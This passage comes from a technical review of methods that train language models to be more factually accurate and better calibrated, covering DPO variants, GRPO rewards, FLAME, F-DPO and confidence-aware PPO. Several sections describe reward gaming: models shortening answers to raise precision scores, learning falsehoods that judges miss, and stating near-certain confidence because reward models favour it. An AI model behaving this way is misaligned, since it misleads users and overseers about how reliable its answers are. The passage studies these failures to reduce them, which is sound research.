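Unlike Mask-DPO, this doesn't remove the misdirected pushes. The answer-level loss pushes the probability of a false sentence in a good answer up, while the sentence-level loss pushes it down. With the published settings of $\beta=0.1$ for answers and $\beta=0.5$ for sentences, the strengths of these two pushes at the start of training are in the ratio $0.1$ to $2\times0.5/N$ for an answer of $N$ sentences, so they are equal at $N=10$. If the code follows the published formula, a false sentence in a good answer of 20 sentences still becomes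 more likely on balance.

Even so, the sentence labels raised precision from 73.3% to 78.4% and $F_1@100$ from 73.1 to 77.1 in one round of training Gemma 2B, a small model. Two more rounds with fresh samples raised precision only to 79.6% but $F_1@100$ to 86.5, mostly because the answers got longer.

*FactAlign* also tests generalisation by training on only 19 of its 38 topics. Adding factuality data to the general preference data raised $F_1@100$ by 7 points on those topics and by 4 points on the others. Amatya and colleagues confirmed that the released model improves on its starting point, but the version they retrained did not.

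### Rewards for precision, detail and relevance

GRPO has the same credit problem as DPO because it usually gives every token in an answer the same advantage. The reward determines which answers get a positive advantage, so it has to weigh true claims against false ones and omissions.

Scoring answers only on precision favours short ones. Suppose a biography has ten claims that each have a 95% chance of being true and ten that each have a 60% chance. Its expected precision is 77.5%. Deleting the second ten raises this to 95%, although it removes, on average, six true claims and only four false ones. Adding a claim raises expected precision only if its chance of being true is higher than the answer's current expected precision.

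Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a reward with three terms:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,I$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims, both from VeriScore. $I$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's answer and 0 otherwise. The last term discourages true statements that don't address the question. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

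The added 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also gives some credit for length, as Amatya and colleagues note. One true claim earns 0.5, and ten true claims earn 0.91. The second term gives more credit for length. For a biography with 16 supported claims out of 20, the first term alone means that another claim raises the expected reward if it has more than a 76% chance of being supported. Adding the second term lowers this threshold to 75% with $\lambda=0.01$ and to 68% with $\lambda=0.1$.

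Chen and colleagues first used SFT to teach Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to reason before answering, with the most precise of ten sampled answers to each prompt as the target. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the average number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5, which clearly shows the bias towards short answers. They then ran GRPO with several versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six sets of questions, and the last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

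| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

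Answers stayed detailed in this experiment when training used precision alone. The number of supported claims rose from 17.5 after SFT to 30.0, perhaps because of the added 1 in the denominator. But without the relevance term, GPT-4o rated the answers lower than the original model's. Chen and colleagues used precision and relevance for their main model and set the weight of the detail term to zero.

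DPO after the same SFT reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, with 25.7 supported claims. Its win rate was only 37.8%. However, its preference pairs ranked answers by precision alone, so the comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the training algorithm. Amatya and colleagues did not reproduce the GRPO gains, though they trained for only a tenth as long.

### Rejecting any answer that contains an error

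The reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, called binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), is simpler. A model compares the whole answer with passages from the web and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. A claim that the passages neither support nor contradict does not lower the reward, whereas VeriScore would count it as unsupported.

Both Yo-Yo Ma biographies would get 0 if the passages exposed at least one error in each, so the reward is the same for 4 errors as for 10. With GRPO, the model learns from a prompt only if some of its eight samples pass and others fail. For many prompts, all the samples got the same reward, so the paper didn't use these labels for DPO.

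Adding a claim can never help an answer pass, so an empty answer would be the safest. The KL penalty therefore has to stop the model from dropping content. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a small $\beta$, the exact solution of the penalised objective removes nearly all the failing answers and keeps the passing ones in their original proportions relative to each other.

Suppose the original model writes a 20-claim biography 90% of the time and a 5-claim biography 10% of the time, and that 5% of the long biographies and 50% of the short ones pass. Among the passing answers, 47% are long and 53% are short. The trained model therefore writes short answers much more often, but it still writes long ones when it can write them without a detectable error.

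Actual training may not reach this solution. With $\beta=0.001$, one model drifted towards short, uninformative answers, and $\beta=0.003$ prevented this. In theory both values lead to nearly the same policy, so the difference probably arises during training.

Binary RAR reduced Qwen3-8B's average share of incorrect claims on two sets of long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. Training with VeriScore as the reward reduced it to 40.6%, and DPO reduced it to 53.4%. The score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, barely changed with Binary RAR (54.7 to 53.9) but dropped to 42.2 with VeriScore. However, the VeriScore reward lacked the relevance term in Chen and colleagues' full reward, so the full reward might have done better.

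*Only Say What You Know* compares the same two kinds of reward in separate training runs. The score combines precision and recall and is averaged over five sets of questions. Both rewards raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B by about 6.5 points but changed the scores of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B by less than a point. The starting model evidently mattered more than the choice between these rewards.

### Checklists for what an answer should cover

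Counting claims gives a trivial fact about a composer the same value as the composer's best-known work. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, instead used a *rubric*, a checklist of the information a good answer to a particular question should contain. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each drafted a rubric, and a third model merged the drafts into at most 25 points, some required and some optional.

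If an answer covers $r_c$ of $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of $o_t$ optional ones, its coverage is

$$C=\begin{cases}0.8\,r_c/r_t&\text{if a required point is missing}\\ 0.8+0.2\,o_c/o_t&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With five required points and five optional ones, an answer that covers all the required points and none of the optional ones scores 0.8, while an answer that covers four required points and all the optional ones scores 0.64. If there are no optional points, covering all the required ones also scores 0.8.

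Wang and colleagues combined coverage, $C$, with a strict measure of support, $G$, which is 1 only if the judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentences. Their preferred reward is $0.5G+0.4C+0.1I$, where $I$ again rewards an answer that beats the original model's. An answer with one error loses half a point but keeps its credit for coverage.

They trained Qwen3-4B with several rewards. The table gives results for questions about a supplied document and for LongFact, where the model answers from memory. "Supported" is the percentage of answers with $G=1$. Both measures are averaged over two judges.

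| Reward | Document: supported | Coverage | Memory: supported | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44% | 60% | 17% | 25% |
| Support only | 81% | 43% | 33% | 27% |
| Support, detail and relevance | 71% | 55% | 25% | 30% |
| Support and coverage | 61% | 72% | 19% | 32% |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 58% | 75% | 22% | 33% |
| Coverage only | 25% | 85% | 10% | 39% |

When models answered from documents, rewarding support alone produced safe answers that left out much of what the question required, while rewarding coverage alone produced more complete answers with weaker support. When models answered from memory, however, rewarding support alone almost doubled the share of fully supported answers without reducing coverage. Adding the checklist raised coverage by 5 or 6 points but reversed most of the gain in fully supported answers. Checklists are therefore harder to justify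 when a model relies on its own knowledge, because requiring a point it never learned encourages it to guess.

### The cost of removing an error

The counts of true and false claims show what each method lost. The table gives averages per answer, except for the ANAH row, which counts sentences over the whole test set. The *FactAlign* counts are estimates from average precision and average length. Wang and colleagues don't report true and false claims separately, so there is no figure for rubrics.

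| Method and test | True: before, after | False: before, after | True claims per false claim removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with FActScore labels, biographies | 16.8, 15.9 | 31.6, 24.0 | 0.12 lost |
| Mask-DPO, biographies | 16.8, 12.2 | 31.6, 15.2 | 0.29 lost |
| Mask-DPO, ANAH | 461, 548 | 476, 161 | 0.28 gained |
| *FactAlign*, Llama 3 8B, LongFact | 87, 104 | 34, 29 | 3.0 gained |
| *FactAlign*, Gemma 2B, LongFact | 52, 108 | 15, 28 | none removed |
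| Chen and colleagues, precision and relevance | 23.5, 29.0 | 22.1, 10.8 | 0.49 gained |
| Chen and colleagues, all three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 23.5, 44.2 | 22.1, 17.0 | 4.1 gained |
| Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B, biographies | 8.8, 8.6 | 21.2, 5.0 | 0.01 lost |

A high ratio isn't always better. Chen and colleagues' reward with $\lambda=0.1$ has the highest ratio, but it removed only 5 false claims per answer, while their main reward removed 11. *FactAlign* raised Gemma 2B's precision but also added about 12 false claims per answer, because the answers became twice as long.

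Random deletion is a useful comparison for the methods that lost true claims. Deleting claims at random from the original Llama biographies would lose 0.53 true claims for each false one. Mask-DPO lost fewer, at 0.29, but still removed many true claims. Ordinary DPO was more selective but removed fewer than half as many errors. Random deletion from the original Qwen biographies would lose 0.42 true claims per false one, while Binary RAR lost only 0.01. Qwen3-8B must already have had some internal signal of which claims were doubtful, and training led it to leave those out.

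## Factual accuracy compared with standard RLHF

Standard RLHF trains a model on general judgements of which answer is better, without a separate check of the facts. *Truthful AI* (2021) anticipated that a model could learn to be truthful this way if people reliably penalise false statements. It also anticipated that if people miss some, perhaps because the statements are complex and hard to evaluate, the model may learn to produce whichever falsehoods earn the most reward.

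### Why a judge may prefer the answer with more errors

Suppose a judge compares two biographies of Yo-Yo Ma. The short one contains 10 claims, one of them false, and the long one contains 25, seven of them false. The judge gives one point for each claim that seems true and subtracts three for each error they notice. The short biography scores 6 and the long one −3 if the judge notices every error, but they score 10 and 25 if the judge notices none. The long biography scores higher unless the judge notices more than about 62% of the errors.

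Some judges are not told to look for errors. In the baseline for FLAME's main experiment, Lin and colleagues had the model score its own answers on a five-point scale. The scoring prompt awards points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clear organisation and expertise, but none specifically for accuracy. After training on these scores with DPO, the model gave more detail, which gave it more chances to be wrong. For example, when asked for famous actors who started their careers on Broadway, the SFT model just listed names, while the DPO model added information about each actor.

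Human judges may have the same weakness. According to *EvidenceRL* (2026), a paper on training models to stay consistent with evidence, human feedback often rewards plausibility over verifiability.

### The FLAME experiment on general instructions

The FLAME pilot covered only biographies. The main experiment used Llama 2 70B and all kinds of instructions, so it could also test whether greater accuracy made the model less helpful.

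For the baseline, Lin and colleagues ran SFT on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers, along with examples of how to score an answer. The resulting model wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 new instructions and scored them. The best and worst answers to an instruction became a preference pair, which gave 18,454 general pairs for DPO.

FLAME changes both stages:

1. The SFT model decides whether each instruction calls for factual knowledge. A request for a brief history of coffee does, but a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon doesn't. About a third of the 3,200 instructions did.
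2. For those instructions, ten answers from the pretrained model replace the human-written one in SFT, so that the model doesn't learn to state unfamiliar facts.
3. A separate reward model scores the factual precision of the four answers to each new factual instruction, using ten Wikipedia passages.
4. The most and least precise answers become a factuality pair, unless their helpfulness scores differ by more than 0.5.
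5. DPO trains on the general pairs and the factuality pairs together.

The filter in step 4 reduces conflict between the two kinds of pair. Suppose the most precise answer scores 3.2 for helpfulness and the least precise one scores 4.1. A factuality pair would favour the first answer and a general pair the second, so FLAME drops the factuality pair. The drawback is that the model is never trained on the cases where accuracy and helpfulness conflict most.

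In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred a model's answer to the baseline's on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, so the baseline scores 50%. The last two columns give FActScores on 241 factual instructions from AlpacaEval and on FAVA, a set of 141 knowledge-intensive instructions. "Mixed" means that SFT used the pretrained model's answers for factual instructions and human answers for the rest.

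| SFT answers | DPO pairs | Win rate | Biographies: FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims | AlpacaEval facts | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 27.1 | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 | 38.6 | 54.4 |
| Human | General (baseline) | 50.0 | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 | 41.6 | 52.9 |
| Human | Factuality | 40.8 | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 48.2 | 57.9 |
| Human | Both | 51.7 | 44.9 | 23.7 | 30.3 | 45.0 | 56.4 |
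| Mixed | None | 29.1 | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 41.4 | 54.2 |
| Mixed | General | 50.4 | 46.3 | 24.0 | 28.7 | 43.9 | 55.0 |
| Mixed | Both (FLAME) | 51.2 | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 | 48.7 | 58.9 |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | | 66.2 | 33.2 | 23.4 | 43.6 | 39.3 | 47.5 |

Ordinary DPO made the model much more helpful, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, but lowered its biography score from 44.7 to 42.3. The biographies became 22% longer, with 3.5 more correct claims and 8.2 more wrong ones. About 30% of the added claims were correct, compared with 44% of the claims before DPO. On the factual instructions from AlpacaEval, ordinary DPO raised the FActScore by 3 points but also raised the number of wrong claims per answer from 29.0 to 34.6. Training on general preferences therefore doesn't always lower precision, but it increased the number of wrong claims on all three test sets.

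By contrast, training on factuality pairs alone raised the biography score to 47.1 and cut the wrong claims to 23.9, but the model won only 40.8% of comparisons with the baseline. The SFT model won 27.1%, so the factuality pairs also made the model more helpful, though less than the general pairs did.

The full method was more accurate than the baseline, with no apparent loss of helpfulness. Its biographies had slightly more correct claims and 6.5 fewer wrong ones. Its win rate of 51.2% on 805 instructions is too close to 50% to count as an improvement, but it suggests the two models are about equally helpful. Amatya and colleagues reproduced the gain in accuracy at this model size, but their win rate was well below the published one.

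FLAME reduces the harm from general preference training, but even with the full method, DPO made the biographies less accurate. Before DPO, the model trained on mixed SFT answers scored 49.5 and made 19.5 wrong claims per biography. Afterwards, it scored 47.9 and made 28.5.

Lin and colleagues include an example in which the models write a biography of the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew. The baseline wrote a detailed answer with many errors, while the FLAME model wrote a shorter answer. For the better-known actor Ji Sung, all the models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies.

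Some of the gain came from changing the SFT answers rather than from penalising wrong ones. This change raised the biography score by 3 to 4 points, depending on which pairs DPO used, while adding factuality pairs to the general ones raised it by 1.6 to 2.6 points. On the other two test sets, the factuality pairs added more (3.4 to 4.8 points) than the SFT answers did (2.1 to 3.7 points). The two effects aren't fully separate, because the SFT model also generates and scores the answers that DPO learns from.

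*Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of SFT on familiar facts, points out two weaknesses in FLAME's SFT stage. The pretrained model's answers may contain false claims; 47% of the claims in the pretrained Llama's own biographies were wrong. Replacing a human answer also throws away any facts in it that the model did know. An alternative called UNIT-cut keeps the human answer and deletes only the claims to which the model gives a low probability.

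### Combining accuracy with helpfulness

Lin and colleagues argue that a single score for helpfulness and factuality tends to give factuality too little weight, so FLAME scores them separately. Their own tests provide little evidence for this argument. In one run, they chose the pairs for the factuality set by adding the helpfulness score to five times the precision score, a multiplier that puts the two on similar scales. The biography score was 45.1 and the win rate 50.1%, compared with 44.9 and 51.7% with separate scores. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

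The choice of instructions for the factuality pairs mattered more. When Lin and colleagues built the pairs from all instructions, the biography score rose from 45.0 to 46.8, but the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%. This makes sense, since a story about a pig on the moon, for example, shouldn't be ranked below another story because it contains more claims that Wikipedia doesn't support.

The same idea failed when the researchers applied it to individual sentences. An opening such as "Of course" contains nothing to check, so they had the SFT model pick out the sentences that made factual claims and scored only those. The biography score dropped to 42.9, probably because the model often picked the wrong sentences.

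The factuality scores were also rough. Lin and colleagues ranked answers by the number of errors the checker found and compared this ranking with one from human annotations. The Kendall correlation between the two was 0.34, which means that, without ties, the checker ordered about two out of three pairs of answers the same way as the human annotations. Scores this noisy still helped, which is encouraging, and better ones might help more.

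### Correcting the preference labels with F-DPO

FLAME adds factuality pairs to the general ones, while F-DPO, which Chaduvula and colleagues introduced, corrects the general pairs themselves. Each answer gets a label $h$, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains a falsehood. If the chosen answer is false and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. The original preference, based on helpfulness, decides the order only when both answers have the same label.

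F-DPO also subtracts a margin from pairs in which a factual answer beats a false one:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)-\lambda\,\Delta h]\big),\qquad \Delta h=h_l-h_w$$

After the swaps, $\Delta h$ is 1 for these pairs and 0 for all others, which keep the ordinary DPO loss. The main experiments used $\lambda=100$. Chaduvula and colleagues don't report $\beta$, so the table assumes 0.1, the default given in *DPO Trainer*, the guide for the TRL software library they trained with. The gap is $\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)$, and the weight, from 0 to 1, is how strongly the pair affects the next update.

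| Gap | DPO: loss | Weight | F-DPO: loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 8.0 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 5.0 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The margin only doubles the pair's weight at the start of training, but it has a bigger effect later. When the gap reaches 50, training has multiplied the odds of the factual answer over the false one by about $5\times10^{21}$. Ordinary DPO then gives the pair almost no weight, while F-DPO still gives it nearly full weight. F-DPO's weight would fall to 0.5 only if training multiplied the odds by $e^{100}$, or about $3\times10^{43}$.

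This calculation also fits the finding that results were good at $\lambda=20$ and changed little between 50 and 100. At $\beta=0.1$, the starting weights for these three margins are 0.88, 0.993 and 0.99995, so a larger margin can increase the weight only slightly.

The constant pressure could be risky because pushing down an already rare answer can cause squeezing. Chaduvula and colleagues found that larger margins widened the gap between the two answers, but the gap can widen without the chosen answer becoming more likely.

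The training data started as about 80,000 general preference pairs from Skywork, with preferences from both human and model judges. GPT-4o-mini labelled every answer under strict instructions to mark even vague or unverifiable answers as false. Some of the rejected answers were invented, with two or three subtle errors in each. Of the 45,000 pairs in the final set, 20,000 had a factual answer preferred over a false one, 15,000 had two factual answers, and 10,000 had two false answers.

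Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven models. The hallucination rate in the table is the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality, first on held-out prompts from the same data and then on AlpacaEval.

| Model | Held-out: before | DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval: before | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
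| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 4.5 |

On the held-out prompts, ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO had a lower rate than ordinary DPO in all seven, but it still raised Gemma 2 2B's rate from 9.8% to 11.6%. Some of these changes are small. The held-out rates are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests about 500 answers per model, so the rise for Gemma 2 2B under F-DPO is about nine answers, and the rise for Qwen2.5-14B under ordinary DPO is about four.

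A bigger problem is that GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so some of the gain may come from the trained model fitting GPT-4o-mini's mistakes, as with ANAH-v2 in Mask-DPO. GPT-4o-mini's scores had a correlation of 0.8 with human judgements on a sample of answers, which is good but doesn't rule this out.

The factuality scores also measured more than accuracy. When a prompt asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, the model trained with ordinary DPO complied, and GPT-4o-mini gave its answer 1 out of 10 for factuality on the grounds that it promoted illegal actions. The F-DPO model refused and got 9. An unknown part of the improvement may therefore come from refusing harmful requests.

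The results on AlpacaEval were much weaker. F-DPO had a lower hallucination rate than ordinary DPO in six of the seven models, but compared with the models before training, the rate fell in four and rose in three. Qwen3-8B had the largest drop on the held-out prompts, from 42.4% to 8.4%, but its rate on AlpacaEval rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. Before training, 49% of Qwen3-8B's answers to the held-out prompts were unhelpful according to GPT-4o-mini, compared with 4% on AlpacaEval, so something other than a lack of knowledge probably lowered the model's held-out scores.

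The best independent evidence comes from TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which have a fixed answer key. Qwen2.5-14B chose the single correct answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

F-DPO didn't seem to make the models less helpful. GPT-4o-mini rated all seven more helpful than before on the held-out prompts. On AlpacaEval, scores hardly changed, except that Llama 3.2 1B improved from 7.30 to 7.60 out of 10 and Qwen3-8B fell from 8.21 to 8.00.

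### What comes from the labels and what from the algorithm

FLAME gives the clearest evidence that labels matter. It trained the same SFT model with the same algorithm on two sets of pairs, and the model made 35.0 wrong claims per biography after training on general pairs, compared with 23.9 after training on factuality pairs. The sets also differed in size and instructions, but those differences seem unlikely to explain why the general pairs increased errors while the factuality pairs reduced them.

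Chaduvula and colleagues tested the swaps and the margin separately. For Qwen2.5-14B, ordinary DPO had a held-out hallucination rate of 8.0%. Swapping the misordered pairs lowered it to 3.6%, with no change to the algorithm. Adding the margin without the swaps lowered it to 3.2%, and using both lowered it to 0.8%. For Gemma 2 9B, ordinary DPO with the swaps had a slightly lower rate than the full method, at 6.4% against 6.8%.

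The margin changes the algorithm, but it also changes the effect of the labels. Without the swaps, a pair with a false chosen answer and a factual rejected one has $\Delta h=-1$, so the formula adds 100 to the gap instead of subtracting it. At $\beta=0.1$, the pair's starting weight is then about 0.00005. If the code follows the formula, the margin effectively removes every pair that would have taught the model to prefer a falsehood, so part of its success comes from better labels.

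Training on factuality labels doesn't guarantee a more accurate model on new subjects, whatever the algorithm. *Beyond Under-Alignment* compared models trained for factuality with various preference-learning algorithms and found that, on data unlike the training data, their accuracy rose very little or fell. The algorithm can still matter when the labels are good. In *TruthRL*'s experiments, models trained with GRPO gave far fewer wrong answers than models trained with DPO, though the two methods used correctness labels in different ways.

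### Comparisons with PPO and human labels

The baselines in both studies are substitutes for standard RLHF as OpenAI practised it in 2022, and use DPO instead of PPO. Lin and colleagues' preferences came entirely from the model itself, and Chaduvula and colleagues' came partly from models.

Llama-2-Chat, which Lin and colleagues label as RLHF, is closer to the original method. It won 66.2% of comparisons with the FLAME baseline but made 43.6 wrong claims per biography, the most of any model they tested. They take this as a sign that standard training can encourage hallucination even when it uses a company's proprietary data. But Meta's training differed from theirs in many ways besides the preference labels, so we can't tell from this comparison what the labels contributed.

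The same objection applies to Tian and colleagues' comparison with Llama-2-Chat. Their models, trained on automatic factuality labels, had about half Llama-2-Chat's share of wrong facts, but the training differed from start to finish. *EvidenceRL* therefore goes too far in citing their work as showing that factuality metrics outperform human-labelled rewards.

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) measured accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions before and after preference training with PPO and DPO. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across all its models and both algorithms. SFT contributed most to the drop, so the result is weak evidence against the preference labels themselves.

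Xu and colleagues' PPO runs with and without refusal pairs come closest to a controlled comparison. However, they tested short answers, and the gain came almost entirely from the model refusing more often. A comparable test for long answers would run PPO twice from the same SFT model, once with human preference labels and once with factuality labels on the same answers, and measure accuracy and helpfulness.

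## Effects on overconfidence

A model can become more accurate and still be as sure of its remaining mistakes as it is of its correct answers. Researchers measure how sure a model is in three ways:

- the probability it gives to its answer, which they read from its token probabilities or estimate by sampling
- the confidence it states, such as "I'm 90% sure"
- its readiness to answer, meaning the share of questions on which it doesn't abstain

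Suppose a model answers "Canberra" in five samples out of eight, a probability of 62.5%, but says "I'm 95% sure" every time and never abstains. Training can change the model's answer probabilities, its stated confidence or how often it abstains without changing the other two. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), for example, found that GPT-4's stated confidence was much better calibrated than the probabilities it gave to its answers.

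### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, often ten, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence in 60 answers, of which 42 are right (70%), and 50% confidence in the other 40, of which 22 are right (55%). Its ECE is $0.6\times0.20+0.4\times0.05=0.14$.

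If the model had stated 64% for all 100 answers, its ECE would be zero, because 64 of them are right. But the stated confidence would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, a weakness of ECE that *Just Ask for Calibration* points out. Researchers therefore often also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 58% for the original model and 50% for one that always states 64%.

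ECE also falls when accuracy rises and confidence stays the same. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding its ECE and accuracy gives its average confidence. This sum is useful to check because training can lower a model's ECE while raising its stated confidence.

### What happens to answer probabilities

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of plots in *GPT-4 Technical Report*. They compare the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the letters A to D on part of MMLU with how often those letters were correct. The two matched closely for the pretrained model and much less closely after post-training. Both versions had about the same average accuracy on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tested, so the model had not simply become worse at such questions. OpenAI's post-training had many components, including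 the factuality data for its reward models, and the plots can't show which of them harmed calibration.

There is a general reason to expect overconfidence from training that rewards correct answers. Suppose a model's most probable answer to a certain kind of question is right 60% of the time, and the model gives it with a probability of 60%, so it is calibrated. If a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, this answer scores 0.6 on average and every alternative scores less, so the model maximises its reward by always giving it. Training pushes the answer's probability towards 100%, but on new questions of the same kind it is still right only 60% of the time. The KL penalty limits this change but does not remove the incentive.

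SFT loss, by contrast, is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer appears in the data. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) likewise argues that SFT produces calibrated probabilities while PPO, GRPO and DPO produce overconfident ones. It proposes restoring calibration with another round of SFT after reinforcement learning. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found significant overconfidence in a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with DPO and also reduced it with further fine-tuning. The squeezing effect may contribute to DPO's overconfidence by moving probability to the model's top answer.

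In practice, though, SFT can do harm too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction tuning can damage calibration, and cites a finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it.

### Reward models that prefer high confidence

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang et al., 2025) examined the reward model as a possible cause of high stated confidence. The researchers took pairs of chosen and rejected answers from RewardBench, a reward model benchmark, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each answer. High scores were random numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were from 0 to 3.

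They first compared two versions of each answer, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. The reward model ArmoRM preferred the high score for 2,884 of the chosen answers and the low score for 89. Low confidence would be more fitting for the rejected answers, but ArmoRM still preferred the high score for 2,598 of them and the low score for 374.

The effect could override answer quality. Without confidence scores, ArmoRM preferred the rejected answer in 8% of pairs. When the rejected answer had a high confidence score and the chosen answer had a low one, that rose to 59%. Tulu 2 7B, a model trained with DPO whose log-probability ratios can serve as a reward, had the same bias, but weaker.

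PPO with such a reward model should teach the policy to state high confidence whether or not it knows the answer. To test this, Leng and colleagues ran PPO on Llama 3 8B with an unmodified reward model and prompts that asked for a confidence score. When the trained model answered GSM8K problems without working them out, it got 10.5% right and had an ECE of 0.895. The ECE equals the share of wrong answers, so the model must have stated full confidence on practically every problem.

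Leng and colleagues describe ordinary PPO, without those prompts, as making calibration worse, but their own results are mixed. Across two models, two answer formats and six tests, ECE rose in only 11 of 24 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B with step-by-step reasoning, ECE on GSM8K fell from 0.437 to 0.257 because accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%. Adding ECE to accuracy implies that the model's average stated confidence rose slightly, from 98.5% to 99.6%. The same calculation gives small increases on the other five tests.

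### Teaching the reward model to prefer doubt about bad answers

Leng and colleagues' first remedy, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Each preference pair becomes four answers: the chosen one with a high and a low confidence score, and the rejected one with a high and a low score. With $h$ for high and $l$ for low, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r(y_w,h)-r(y_w,l))+\log\sigma(r(y_l,l)-r(y_l,h))\big]$$

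The reward model therefore learns to prefer "Canberra, confidence 9" to "Canberra, confidence 2", and "Sydney, confidence 2" to "Sydney, confidence 9". Before this training, one reward model preferred high confidence for 94% of rejected answers. Afterwards, it preferred low confidence for 62% of them. Its ranking of answers without confidence scores hardly changed.

PPO-M doesn't need reference answers because it treats the chosen response as the good one. This is a weakness for factual questions, since the preferred answer in general preference data may be confident but false. Labels from a fact-checker would suit the method better.

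The second remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the answer before the reward model sees it, which gives an unbiased reward $\hat r$. It then compares $\hat r$ with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards:

$$r=\hat r+w\,(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Here $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$ is 2. If an answer scores one point above average, stating full confidence adds a point and stating zero confidence subtracts a point. If it scores one point below average, the signs reverse.

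The table gives results for Llama 3 8B with step-by-step reasoning.

| Training | GSM8K: ECE | Accuracy | CommonsenseQA: ECE | Accuracy | TruthfulQA: ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.437 | 54.8% | 0.193 | 71.0% | 0.444 | 41.7% |
| PPO | 0.257 | 73.9% | 0.177 | 73.6% | 0.473 | 41.1% |
| PPO-M | 0.191 | 77.0% | 0.156 | 73.5% | 0.428 | 43.7% |
| PPO-C | 0.155 | 76.4% | 0.117 | 71.9% | 0.329 | 46.8% |

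PPO-C had a lower ECE than ordinary PPO in all 24 comparisons, and PPO-M did in 23, mostly with little change in accuracy. But an ECE of 0.329 on TruthfulQA, the test closest to factual hallucination, is still very high.

A version for DPO adds the two confidence comparisons to the ordinary DPO loss. With Mistral 7B on GSM8K, it lowered ECE from 0.418 to 0.189 and raised accuracy from 57.2% to 61.6%. On TruthfulQA, ECE fell from 0.325 to 0.176, but ordinary DPO on the same new pairs had already lowered it to 0.217, so most of that improvement didn't come from the confidence comparisons. On SciQ, a set of science questions, ordinary DPO on the new pairs had a lower ECE than the confidence version (0.021 against 0.055), so Leng and colleagues are wrong to say that their version had the lowest ECE on all six tests.

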